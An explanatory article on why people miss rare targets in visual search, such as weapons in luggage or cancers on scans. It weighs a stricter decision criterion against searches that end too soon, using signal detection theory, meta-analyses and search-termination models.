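# Why rare targets are missed: a stricter criterion or a search that ends too soon

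## What is the low-prevalence effect, and what are the two explanations?

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A target is what the searcher is looking for, such as a knife in a suitcase, a tumour on an X-ray, or a letter T in a field of Ls. Prevalence is the share of trials, or of real cases, that contain a target. It is 50% or more in most laboratory searches but often far lower outside the laboratory. For example, a North American breast-screening programme can expect three or four cancers in every thousand women (0.3–0.4%). In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) gives such cases as the reason for studying searches in which targets are rare.

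Researchers in medical imaging were the first to suggest that low prevalence might bias what radiologists report, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Cognitive psychologists interested in airport baggage screening later tried to isolate the cause. Older research on vigilance had already suggested that people overlook rare signals, but those signals were brief. A mammogram or an image of a suitcase stays on the screen until the viewer moves on, so a blink at the wrong moment can't explain a missed target.

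### The standard experiment

A volunteer works through hundreds of trials on a screen. Each trial starts with a small cross in the centre for half a second, followed by a display of items. The volunteer looks for as long as they like, then presses one of two keys, "present" or "absent". The display vanishes and the next trial begins.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, used a simple display of twelve black Ls on a white background, each in one of four orientations. On trials with a target, a T replaced one of the Ls. The upright of each L stood slightly in from the end of the bar, which made the Ls look more like Ts, so a single glance at the whole screen would seldom show whether a T was present. With targets on 10% of trials, volunteers took about 2.8 seconds on average to decide correctly that there was no T.

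Other versions of the task are closer to searching a suitcase. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff showed volunteers 3, 6, 12 or 18 photographs of objects, in grey, partly blurred and rotated at random. The volunteers searched for a tool, such as a hammer or a wrench, among toys, clothing, birds, and fruit and vegetables. Fleck and Mitroff told them to treat the job like airport security, keeping the trials moving but letting no tool through.

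The experimenter then changes the proportion of trials that contain a target. The objects, keys and instructions can stay the same, and a hammer is just as visible whether it appears in 1% or 50% of displays. If people miss it more often when it is rare, they must be searching or judging differently.

An observer can press the "present" key as soon as a target comes into view. Nothing in the display prompts the other key, which gives a target-absent response ("no target here") and ends the search. To press it, the observer has to decide that they have searched enough.

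Two possible answers and two possible states of the display make four outcomes:

| | The display contains a target | The display contains no target |
|---|---|---|
| The observer answers "present" | Hit | False alarm |
| The observer answers "absent" | Miss | Correct rejection |

Researchers calculate the miss rate from the left-hand column alone, as the share of displays containing a target on which the observer answered "absent". They calculate the false-alarm rate from the right-hand column, as the share of displays without a target on which the observer answered "present". Having fewer targets therefore does not by itself raise the miss rate. Ten misses out of a hundred targets and one miss out of ten are both 10%.

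### What happened when targets became rare

The modern research began with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in Nature in 2005. Volunteers who were not professional screeners looked for tools among other objects, in pictures that imitated some of the ambiguity and overlap of an X-rayed bag. After each answer, they learned whether it was right. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% at 10% prevalence, and 30% at 1% prevalence.

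At 1% prevalence, only twenty of 2,000 trials contain a target, so a volunteer has to press "absent" nearly 2,000 times to give the experimenter twenty chances to see a miss. Performance at low prevalence can also look good from the outside. Somebody who misses 30% of targets at 1% prevalence makes 3 misses in every 1,000 trials, while somebody who misses 7% at 50% prevalence makes 35. A supervisor who counted only correct answers would therefore see an improvement at low prevalence, even though the observer was missing a larger share of the targets.

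Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner also found that volunteers gave "absent" answers faster when targets were rare, which suggests that they searched less. The researchers proposed that a long run of correct rejections leads observers to end each search a little sooner, until they give up in less time than it takes, on average, to find a target. But Wolfe reports that false alarms fell as misses rose. The volunteers had become less likely to call something a tool when it was not one, which suggests that they needed more evidence to report a target.

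The basic result has held up well in the laboratory. Fleck and Mitroff repeated the comparison with twenty volunteers. Ten of them, like the participants in the 2005 study, could not take back an answer. Those ten missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% prevalence and 31% at 2%, while their false-alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06%. They were not told whether their answers were right. Their misses rose even though the experimenters had warned them that targets would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically.

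In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes another experiment, in which members of the public searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. The threats were the same in both conditions, but the amount of harmless luggage differed, as if 20 threats lay among 40 bags in one condition and among 1,000 in the other. People missed about 20% of the threats at the higher prevalence and about 40% at the lower. Looking across the literature, Caruso and colleagues describe miss rates that rise from around 10% to 30% or 40% when only prevalence changes.

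It is harder to establish whether trained people at work show the same effect, because a hospital cannot control how many of its patients have cancer and may never learn that a tumour was missed. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe got around this at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston by adding 100 breast-screening cases, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary workload. They added one or two a week over nine months, so cancer stayed rare. A comparison group of radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session. Wolfe reports in Scientific American that the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the session and 30% in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large and in the same direction as the laboratory results.

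Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 study of radiologists, by Gur, Rockette and colleagues, that found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately they detected disease. They note that a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and reads fewer than 100 a day, whereas their own volunteers got through 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes. The Boston result came later and from a real clinic, which makes it hard to dismiss the effect as a product of fast laboratory tasks. But we can't infer the size of the effect in a particular workplace from a laboratory percentage.

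One kind of target can also be rare even when targets in general are not. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the gap may come from how conspicuous the items were, since the rare and common items were different objects. But we would expect this pattern if players adjusted their search to the items they encountered.

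### Two ways to miss a knife

A person searching a display repeatedly faces two questions, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Search Gets Real* puts as "is this my target?" and "is it time to quit searching?" The searcher picks out a promising item and decides whether it is the target. The search ends if the answer is yes. Otherwise, the searcher either quits or picks out another item and repeats the process. The searcher can miss a target by wrongly rejecting it or by quitting before picking it out.

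Suppose a suitcase passes through an airport X-ray machine with a knife in one corner. A sceptical screener looks at the corner, sees a thin metal shape, and decides it is probably a pen. After months of bags in which every such shape was a pen, this screener stops the belt only for something that looks much more like a knife. An impatient screener looks over the middle of the bag, finds nothing, and moves the belt on before checking the corner, where they might well have recognised the knife.

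One explanation is that rarity makes people demand more evidence, like the sceptical screener. They have a stricter item criterion, which is the evidence an observer needs before calling an inspected item the target. The other explanation is that rarity makes people stop sooner, like the impatient screener. They have a lower quitting threshold, which is the point at which an observer who has found nothing stops searching and answers "absent".

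The two explanations are compatible, since one person could both apply a stricter criterion and end the search too soon, even on the same bag. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) combines them in one model, in which prevalence separately affects how people judge each item and when they answer "absent". CREST's *detecting rare targets*, a guide based on the work of three psychologists, also lists both behaviours: people search less persistently before deciding that a target is absent, and they often look at a rare target without identifying it. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) still pairs a stricter standard with a shorter search. The dispute is over how much of the rise in misses each explanation accounts for, and in which tasks.

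People reasonably search less and want better proof when they don't expect to find a target. Wolfe's example in Scientific American is a walk in the local park with a friend who suggests looking for lions. A sensible person would glance around briefly and not shout at a patch of light brown in the corner of one eye. On safari in the Serengeti, the same person might search all day and shout at that same patch. In baggage screening and mammography, targets are also unlikely, but somebody still has to find them.

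Both screeners miss the knife and let the bag through, and in the laboratory both would have pressed the same key, so their errors look identical. But they need different help. Suppose the airport slows the belt and gives everyone ten more seconds per bag. The impatient screener now reaches the corner and finds the knife, provided they spend the extra time searching and not just waiting. The sceptical screener has already seen the thin metal shape there and decided against it, and more time doesn't change how much evidence they require.

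To help the sceptical screener, the airport would have to lower the amount of evidence needed to stop a bag, for instance by telling staff to open any bag that contains a doubtful shape. Most doubtful shapes are harmless objects such as pens, so more passengers would have to wait while staff unpacked their luggage. The change also wouldn't help screeners find a knife in a corner they hadn't looked at. An airport that guessed wrong about why its screeners miss knives could therefore slow its queues, or open many more bags, and still miss about as many knives as before.

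The same question arises with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages on someone's behalf. An agent may show its user an approval request, which is a prompt to allow or refuse an action it proposes. If nearly all such requests are harmless and the user approves a harmful one, the user may have read the dangerous part and judged it routine, or may have pressed "allow" before reaching it.

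## Do people demand more evidence when targets are rare?

If people demand more evidence when targets are rare, they should miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, because they will dismiss more doubtful shapes, whether or not they are targets. Both changes appeared in the 2005 search for tools and again when Fleck and Mitroff repeated it. But raw error rates don't show how much stricter people became, or whether they also became worse at telling a hammer from a toy. Researchers separate these two effects using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty.

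### Separating ability from bias

A screener's impression of each bag can be treated as a single number, which is higher the more likely the bag seems to contain a weapon. Most harmless bags score low, but one with a hairdryer at an odd angle may score quite high. Bags with weapons score higher on average, though one with a knife seen edge-on may score lower than the bag with the hairdryer. A graph of how often each score occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless bags and one for bags with weapons.

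The curves overlap, so no rule can sort the bags perfectly. The screener chooses a cut-off and answers "present" for every bag that scores above it. The share of the weapon curve above the cut-off is the hit rate, and the share below it is the miss rate. The share of the harmless curve above the cut-off is the false-alarm rate. A higher cut-off therefore produces more misses and fewer false alarms.

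Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how wide a bell curve is. The online tutorial *Signal Detection Theory* gives an example with one centre at 0 and the other at 3, so d′ is 3. Sensitivity depends on the images and on the observer's eyesight and training, while the observer controls the cut-off.

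The curves can't be observed directly, but an experimenter can calculate d′ and the cut-off from the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F. The calculation uses a function called z, which gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given proportion of the area lies. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) ≈ 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) ≈ −1.

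Put the centre of the harmless curve at 0, the centre of the weapon curve at d′, and the cut-off at k. The share of the harmless curve above k is F, so k = −z(F). The share of the weapon curve above k is H, so d′ − k = z(H). Adding the two equations gives the sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measured criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves, or k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates:

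c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is 0, the observer has no bias towards "present" or "absent". A positive c means a bias towards "absent". For example, an observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.

Suppose this observer's miss rate rises from 16% to 31%. If the observer has become worse at recognising weapons, so that d′ has dropped to 1 while c has stayed at 0, the false-alarm rate will also have risen to 31%. If the observer has kept the same ability but raised the cut-off by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate will have fallen to about 7%. Only the false-alarm rate distinguishes the two cases.

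The formulas can be applied to the rates that Fleck and Mitroff reported for the volunteers who could not take back an answer, and to a larger experiment with 141 volunteers, which Peltier and Becker (2017) describe in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

| Experiment | Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and Mitroff | 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 |
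| Fleck and Mitroff | 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 |
| Peltier and Becker | 50% | 42% | 2.0% | 2.3 | 0.93 |
| Peltier and Becker | 10% | 60% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 1.45 |

In both experiments, sensitivity hardly changed, while the criterion rose as targets became rarer. These values come from group averages, and a few accidental key presses could change them, because a false-alarm rate of 0.06% is less than one false alarm in a thousand displays. But the pattern is what a stricter criterion would produce.

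Researchers calculate the measured criterion, c, from final answers to whole displays, whereas the item criterion applies to a single inspected item. A knife that nobody looked at therefore affects c in the same way as one that somebody looked at and dismissed, so early stopping might produce some of the shift in c.

### Where the cut-off should be

An observer who wants to minimize the total harm from errors should move the cut-off when prevalence changes. The best position depends on how the two possible mistakes, missing a target and reporting one that isn't there, compare.

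Take a bag that scores exactly k. Let p be the prevalence of weapons. The chance that a bag contains a weapon and scores k is proportional to p times the height of the weapon curve at k. The chance that it is harmless and scores k is proportional to (1 − p) times the height of the harmless curve. Answering "absent" risks the cost of a miss, and answering "present" risks the cost of a false alarm. At the best cut-off the two risks are equal:

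p × (height of weapon curve) × (cost of a miss) = (1 − p) × (height of harmless curve) × (cost of a false alarm)

The ratio of the weapon curve's height to the harmless curve's height at the cut-off has its own symbol, β. It measures how much more likely that score is from a bag with a weapon than from a harmless one. Rearranging the equation and taking natural logarithms gives:

ln β = ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

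For two bell curves of equal width, ln β is also equal to c × d′. (The logarithm of the ratio of heights at k is kd′ − d′²/2, which is d′ times the distance of k from the midpoint.) The best criterion is therefore:

c = ln β / d′

If the two errors are equally costly, the second logarithm is zero and only prevalence and sensitivity matter. An observer with a d′ of 2 should then behave as follows:

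| Prevalence | Best c | Targets missed | False alarms | How many times worse a miss must be to bring c back to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 9 |
| 2% | 1.95 | 83% | 0.16% | 49 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 99 |

At 2% prevalence, there are 49 harmless bags for each bag with a weapon. The natural logarithm of 49 is 3.89, and dividing it by a d′ of 2 gives a criterion, c, of about 1.95. An observer who uses this criterion makes as few total errors as possible but misses about 83% of the weapons.

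This follows from counting every error equally. At 2% prevalence, 20 of every 1,000 bags contain weapons. With c at 1.95, the observer misses about 17 weapons and wrongly stops one or two harmless bags, for about 18 errors. With c at 0, the same observer misses only three weapons but wrongly stops about 156 harmless bags. Someone who passed every bag without looking would make 20 errors, only about two more than the observer's lowest possible total.

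If missing a weapon is 49 times as bad as stopping a harmless bag, however, the two logarithms cancel and the best c is 0 again. With misses weighted this way, the strict observer's errors total about 813 units per thousand bags, compared with about 311 for the neutral observer. A stricter criterion is therefore sensible when misses do little harm, but not when they are as serious as missed bombs and tumours. At the 0.3–0.4% prevalence of North American breast screening, a missed cancer would have to count as roughly 250 to 330 times worse than a false alarm to justify a neutral criterion. Some people would put the ratio higher and others lower. Signal detection theory can't settle that question, but it does show how bad a given criterion implies a miss is.

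The same odds call for a bigger shift in criterion when targets are harder to recognise. If 2% of trials contain a target and misses and false alarms are equally bad, an observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 4 who uses the best criterion would miss only about 15% of targets. An observer with a d′ of 1 would do best to report almost nothing.

Real volunteers became stricter as targets became rarer, but by less than this ideal. Between 50% and 2% prevalence, Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers raised c by about 0.8, roughly three-quarters of the best shift for observers with the same sensitivity who treat misses and false alarms as equally bad. Between 50% and 10%, Peltier and Becker's volunteers made a little over half of the best shift. But Fleck and Mitroff had told their volunteers to let no tool through, and anyone who treated a miss as 49 times worse than a false alarm would have had no reason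 to become stricter at 2% prevalence. Both groups also leaned towards "absent" at 50% prevalence, where the best c is 0 for an observer who treats both errors as equally bad.

Other experiments confirm that people adjust their criterion to costs as well as to prevalence. Layher and Miller (2020) gave people tests of memory and visual detection, and induced biases through instructions, payoffs and changes in how often each answer was correct. The size of each person's shift was stable across sessions and both kinds of test. Personality, motivation and performance on other cognitive tasks did not explain the differences between people. An average shift can therefore include some observers who hardly change their criterion and others who change it a great deal.

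In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had volunteers look for several targets at once, some rarer than others. Detection improved step by step as a target became more common. Paying people more for finding rare targets made them better at it, but not enough to cancel the effect of rarity.

### Searching luggage for guns and knives

The volunteers in the 2005 experiment made so few false alarms that it was difficult to estimate their sensitivity and criterion. Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues therefore used a more realistic and more confusing task in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, which the researchers made by adding overlapping images of separate objects to images of empty bags. The volunteers mistook harmless objects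 for weapons often enough for the researchers to calculate both sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).

The volunteers missed 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one. When only 2% did, they missed 46% and raised fewer false alarms.

According to the signal detection analysis, the difference was mainly in the criterion. If sensitivity is constant, an increase in misses from 20% to 46% corresponds to raising the criterion by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. This moderate shift is much smaller than the 1.95 standard deviations that would be best for an observer with a d′ of 2 and equal costs for misses and false alarms, but it more than doubles the proportion of weapons missed.

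The researchers also had pairs of volunteers search the same bags separately. At low prevalence, both members of a pair tended to miss the same weapons. Godwin (2009) takes this as evidence against haste alone, since careless searchers would be unlikely to overlook the same targets. A stricter criterion explains the overlap, because the weapons that look least like weapons fall below everyone's cut-off first. But two people who search the obvious places first and then stop could also miss the same knife in a dark corner, so the evidence isn't decisive.

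In a study published in 2011, Evans, Tambouret and colleagues found that professionals also adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare. They tested cytologists, who examine cells for signs of disease, on images from cervical screening tests. When abnormal cases were rare (2% for the American readers and 5% for the British), the cytologists missed a larger share of them and raised false alarms less often than when half the cases were abnormal. Their ability to tell abnormal cases from normal ones did not change significantly.

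The distinction between criterion and sensitivity also helps in interpreting the apparent exception from radiology, the 2003 study by Gur, Rockette and colleagues. Their 14 radiologists read chest images at prevalences between 2% and 28% and rated their confidence that disease was present from 1 to 100, instead of answering "present" or "absent". The researchers used those ratings to measure how well each reader separated diseased from healthy chests across all possible cut-offs. A stricter cut-off would not change that measure, so the result is compatible with a stable d′ and a shifting c, but it does not show that c shifted. The ratings even moved the other way, with radiologists somewhat more confident that disease was present when it was rarer.

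Sensitivity does sometimes fall a little when targets are rarer. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, found lower sensitivity at low and medium prevalence than at high prevalence. But the change was tiny compared with the change in criterion, and Miyazaki attributed the prevalence effect mainly to a stricter criterion.

### What the combined evidence shows

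A single experiment could give a misleading estimate of either measure. In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis (a statistical combination of results from many studies) on the subject so far. It included 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence of 1% to 30% and a medium prevalence of 40% to 60%. The tasks ranged from finding a T among Ls to reading medical images.

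They used Hedges' g to put such different tasks on one scale. It divides the difference between two conditions by the typical spread of scores within them. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative g means the measure was higher when targets were rare.

| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
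| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The average shift in criterion was 1.8 times the spread in scores, which is very large by the standards of psychology. Because g is in units of that spread, a g of 1.80 does not mean that c itself rose by 1.80. The last column shows the range in which Caruso and colleagues would expect the result of a similar new experiment to fall. For the criterion, that range is entirely below zero, so a new study should find at least some shift towards "absent", but the shift could be anything from slight to enormous.

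The average change in sensitivity was not statistically significant. The interval includes a small loss of sensitivity at low prevalence, like the one Miyazaki found, but a loss of that size could not account for the rise in misses.

Caruso and colleagues then tested whether features of the experiments predicted the size of the shift, and found two that did. One was trial-level feedback, which tells observers after each answer whether it was right. Shifts were larger in experiments with this feedback than in those without it, by about 0.97 in g (95% interval 0.08 to 1.86). One possible reason is that constant confirmation of correct rejections teaches people how rare targets are. Laboratory experiments with such feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn of their mistakes.

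The shift was also larger when the two prevalences were further apart, by about 0.054 for each extra percentage point. The gaps ranged from 25 to 48 points, so the predicted shift is about 1.2 larger at the widest gap than at the narrowest. This suggests that people respond to how rare targets are, rather than just switching to a special mode when targets are rare. But most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, so there is little evidence about prevalences below 1% or above 10%.

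The other comparisons showed no reliable differences. Professionals shifted about as much as novices, and neither the type of image nor a time limit made a clear difference. Feedback at the end of a block of trials had no detectable effect either, but all six estimates for it came from one publication. The researchers ran 24 such tests, 12 on each measure, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 would look significant by chance. They had predicted both of the significant results, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the evidence for those results is much weaker than for the shift itself.

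The direction of the shift looks secure, but there are also reasons to doubt the exact size of the average (g = −1.80). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with unimpressive results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between experiments are the likelier cause, and they point out that a few missing null results would not overturn an effect this large. Either way, the largest and most precise studies found smaller shifts than the average. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met the inclusion criteria had usable data.

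Horowitz's earlier meta-analysis, *Prevalence in visual search* (2017), reached the same main conclusion from 37 comparisons in 13 publications, five of them medical studies and eight from psychology laboratories. In both groups, the criterion became stricter at low prevalence, with little sign of a consistent change in sensitivity. The two meta-analyses are not independent, since seven of Horowitz's 13 publications also appear in the newer one. But the newer one includes 22 other publications, and they did not change the overall result.

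The two analyses disagree about which kinds of search are most affected. Horowitz found smaller criterion shifts in simulated baggage searches than in searches for simple shapes. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of image, but had too little data on shapes to judge them. They suggest the disagreement may come from how the analyses handled several results from one publication. Such results tend to resemble each other, so treating them as separate evidence can make a pattern look firmer than it is. Caruso and colleagues corrected for this, while Horowitz described no such correction. The two analyses also drew on different publications, so it remains unclear whether baggage searches are less vulnerable.

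Even without early stopping, c can shift for more than one reason, as Trueblood (2019) showed with a model that follows each decision over time. In this model, evidence from an image builds up unevenly until it reaches one of two boundaries, "present" or "absent". Rarity could move the starting point closer to the "absent" boundary, so that the observer leans towards "absent" before the image appears and needs more evidence to answer "present". Or it could bias the evidence, so that the same image seems less like a target. A standard analysis would show a stricter criterion in both cases.

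To separate the two, Trueblood and colleagues used a neural network to estimate how target-like each image was, then fitted the model to people's answers and response times. Novices were mainly biased towards one answer, while experts were mainly biased in how they perceived the images. So a novice who misses a rare target may be requiring stronger evidence, while an expert who misses it may see it as more ordinary.

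## How do people decide to stop looking when they have found nothing?

A screener who has checked ten objects in a suitcase and judged that none is a weapon still has to decide whether to check an eleventh. The item criterion doesn't determine that decision. Finding a target ends a search, but nothing in a display without a target marks the target as absent. People notice an orange item among red and green ones at once, however many items there are. They are just as quick to answer "absent" when there is no orange item, even though, as *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* points out, nothing in that display can draw their attention.

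The rule "stop once you have looked at everything" is hard to apply to a real scene, because it is unclear what "everything" would include. Wolfe, Hong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mixing it up* that someone looking for a coffee mug at a picnic doesn't examine every leaf on the trees.

Laboratory displays do have a definite number of items, and some response times seem to fit a complete check. *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) describes a search for a 2 among 5s in which each extra item added 43 milliseconds to the response time when the 2 was there and 95 when it wasn't. The second figure should be about double the first if people find a target halfway through the items on average but check all of them before answering "absent". But the ratio is often above two, and the time people spend on a display with no target varies with how common targets are. In *The effects of local prevalence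 and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011), volunteers searched X-ray images of bags, each holding 18 objects, for guns and knives. They took 1.2 seconds on average to answer "absent" when 6% of bags held a weapon, 1.5 seconds at 50% and 2.7 seconds at 94%. Unless they spent more than twice as long on each object at the highest prevalence as at the lowest, they can't have checked every object in all three conditions.

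### A list of promising items

In 1996, Chun and Wolfe proposed a model in which people check only the items that look worth checking. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, describe how it works:

1. The visual system takes in the whole display at once and assigns each item an activation, which is higher the more the item resembles the target.
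2. Items whose activation exceeds a cut-off, the activation threshold, qualify for inspection.
3. The searcher inspects the item with the highest activation and decides whether it is the target.
4. If it isn't, the searcher moves to the item with the next highest activation. The search ends with "present" if an inspected item passes as the target, and with "absent" when no qualifying items are left.

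A screener looking for a knife would start with long metal shapes and might never inspect the socks. Raising the activation threshold leaves fewer items to inspect, so the searcher quits sooner, which amounts to a lower quitting threshold.

In this model, a knife lying edge-on could have so little activation that it never gets on the list. The screener could also inspect the knife and reject it, which is why Wolfe and Van Wert's 2010 model has a separate decision about each item. A short list could cause misses even when a display moves past at a fixed pace and nobody can quit early.

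### How experience changes the list

In Chun and Wolfe's model, the activation threshold rises a little after each correct "absent" answer, so the searcher inspects slightly less next time. It drops sharply after a miss, so the searcher inspects more. Chun and Wolfe found a matching pattern in response times, with "absent" answers gradually becoming faster over a run of correct ones, then much slower after a miss.

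A made-up example shows what happens when targets become rare. Suppose each display has 20 items, with activations of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100. The threshold starts at 40, so the searcher inspects the 12 items above it. A correct "absent" answer raises the threshold by 1, a miss lowers it by 10, and finding a target leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a searcher completes 20 trials. At 50% prevalence, displays with and without a target alternate, and the searcher misses only the target on trial 12. At 5% prevalence, only trial 12 has a target, which the searcher may find or miss. The table gives the threshold, with the number of items the searcher will inspect in brackets.

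| | 50% prevalence, one miss | 5% prevalence, target found | 5% prevalence, target missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 (12) | 40 (12) | 40 (12) |
| After trial 10 | 45 (11) | 50 (10) | 50 (10) |
| After trial 12 | 36 (13) | 51 (10) | 41 (12) |
| After trial 20 | 40 (12) | 59 (9) | 49 (11) |

At 50% prevalence, ten small rises and one large drop cancel out. At 5%, there are 19 small rises and at most one drop, so the searcher ends up inspecting fewer items even after missing the only target. A target with an activation of 55 would be on the list at the start, but not after a run in which the searcher found the one target.

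The threshold settles when the rises and drops balance. Let p be the prevalence and m the miss rate, and ignore the few false alarms. Correct "absent" answers make up a share 1 − p of all trials, and misses make up a share p × m. The balance is therefore:

(1 − p) × (rise after a correct "absent") = p × m × (drop after a miss)

In the example the drop is ten times the rise, so the miss rate is m = 0.1 × (1 − p)/p, where p is the prevalence. The miss rate is 10% at 50% prevalence and 90% at 10% prevalence. Below about 9% prevalence, even missing every target would not produce enough drops to balance the rises, so the threshold climbs until the searcher inspects nothing. Volunteers miss more when targets are rare, but they don't miss everything, so this simple rule exaggerates the effect.

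People also adjust more slowly than the example suggests. When Ishibashi and colleagues compared stretches of ten trials that happened to contain more or fewer targets, they found little or no effect on how long volunteers searched the next empty bag. A larger data set, from 20 people who each searched for a T among Ls 600 times, did show a small effect. The researchers concluded that people form their sense of prevalence over several dozen trials.

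People have some sense of when to stop searching before they practise a task. In *Efficient search termination without task experience*, Mazor and Fleming asked volunteers to look for a red dot, which was absent from the first four displays. The dot would have been easy to spot among blue dots alone but harder among blue dots and red squares. Volunteers gave up sooner on the easy displays and on those with fewer items, even though they had not yet seen or missed a target.

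Wolfe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by mixing several kinds of search at random. People stopped at about the same times as when they did each task in a separate block. A single stopping rule for the whole mixture would have made them search too long in the easy tasks and miss more targets in the hard ones. They still slowed down after misses, fairly consistently in the blocks and less clearly in the mixture. Experience in an experiment therefore seems to fine-tune an estimate that people bring with them.

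### A signal that builds up over time

To inspect items until none are left, a searcher must remember which ones they have rejected. In 1998, Horowitz and Wolfe made this impossible by moving all the items every tenth of a second, and people still found targets just as efficiently. They concluded that search has no memory. Other researchers disputed this, and Wolfe now considers it too strong, but he assumes that people keep track of only the last four to six items they rejected. With so little memory, someone searching a display of 20 items could not tell when they had finished.

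Wolfe's latest model, Guided Search 6, therefore replaces the list with a quitting signal, which represents a growing sense of having searched long enough. In his simulation, the searcher selects a new item every 50 milliseconds and can identify up to five at once. The quitting signal starts to build after the first identification. If it reaches a threshold before any item has been accepted as the target, the searcher answers "absent". The signal is noisy, so it sometimes builds unusually fast and ends a search early. The threshold is proportional to the number of items, so the searcher has more time for a crowded display.

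The quitting threshold falls by one step after a correct "absent" answer and rises by a much larger amount after a miss. Wolfe set the rise, in steps, at 1/(2 × e × p), where e is the miss rate the searcher aims for at 50% prevalence. With an aim of 8%, a miss raises the threshold by 12.5 steps at 50% prevalence and by 62.5 steps at 10%. Each miss therefore has a larger effect when targets are rare. Balancing the rises and falls as before gives:

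m = 2 × e × (1 − p)

Under this rule, the miss rate cannot exceed twice the rate at 50% prevalence. The volunteers in Ishibashi and colleagues' experiment, who learned after each bag whether they were right, missed 6% of weapons at that prevalence. The next table shows what each rule would then predict at the other two prevalences.

| Prevalence | Misses if the steps stay the same size | Misses with Wolfe's adjustment | Misses by the volunteers |
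|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94% | 11% | 15% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 94% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2% |

Wolfe's adjustment comes much closer than the fixed-step rule, though blocks of 300 trials may have been too short for that rule to take full effect. His adjustment would not fit every experiment. In the 2005 search for tools, for example, the miss rate was about four times as high at 1% prevalence as at 50%. Wolfe does not claim that his step sizes are exact.

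Guided Search 6 also adjusts the item criterion. After finding a target, the simulated searcher is slightly more willing to accept the next candidate, and after a false alarm it is much less willing. Wolfe ran 10,000 trials at each of five prevalences from 10% to 90%. When targets were rarer, the simulated searcher gave "absent" answers faster and its measured criterion was stricter, while sensitivity changed little. Human volunteers show the same pattern. The simulation no longer reproduced it when Wolfe switched off either adjustment.

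This is some evidence that rarity affects both decisions, but a different model might need it to affect only one. Other stopping rules can produce similar results. *Competitive guided search* (Moran, Zehetleitner and colleagues, 2013) describes a model in which an option to quit competes with the items to be chosen next. Wolfe found that rules giving the searcher some chance of quitting at each moment worked about as well as a signal building towards a threshold.

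### When is another second worth it?

These models describe how people might stop searching, but they don't specify when people should stop. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes the decision as a trade-off between saving time and risking a miss. The risk depends on how likely it is that there is still a target to find.

Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability in searching*, shows how that probability falls during a fruitless search. Suppose a target is equally likely to be in any of several places, and the searcher always recognises it. If the prevalence is p and the searcher has checked a share s of the places without success, the probability that a target is there is:

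p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)

At 50% prevalence, checking half the places and finding nothing lowers the probability that a target is present from 50% to 33%. A searcher who wanted to lower it to 5% would have to check 94.7% of the places, and would miss about one target in twenty. At 10% prevalence, the same searcher could stop after 52.6% of the places, and would miss nearly half the targets. At 5% or lower, the searcher would not need to look at all. A person who always accepts the same remaining risk will therefore miss a much larger share of targets when they are rare.

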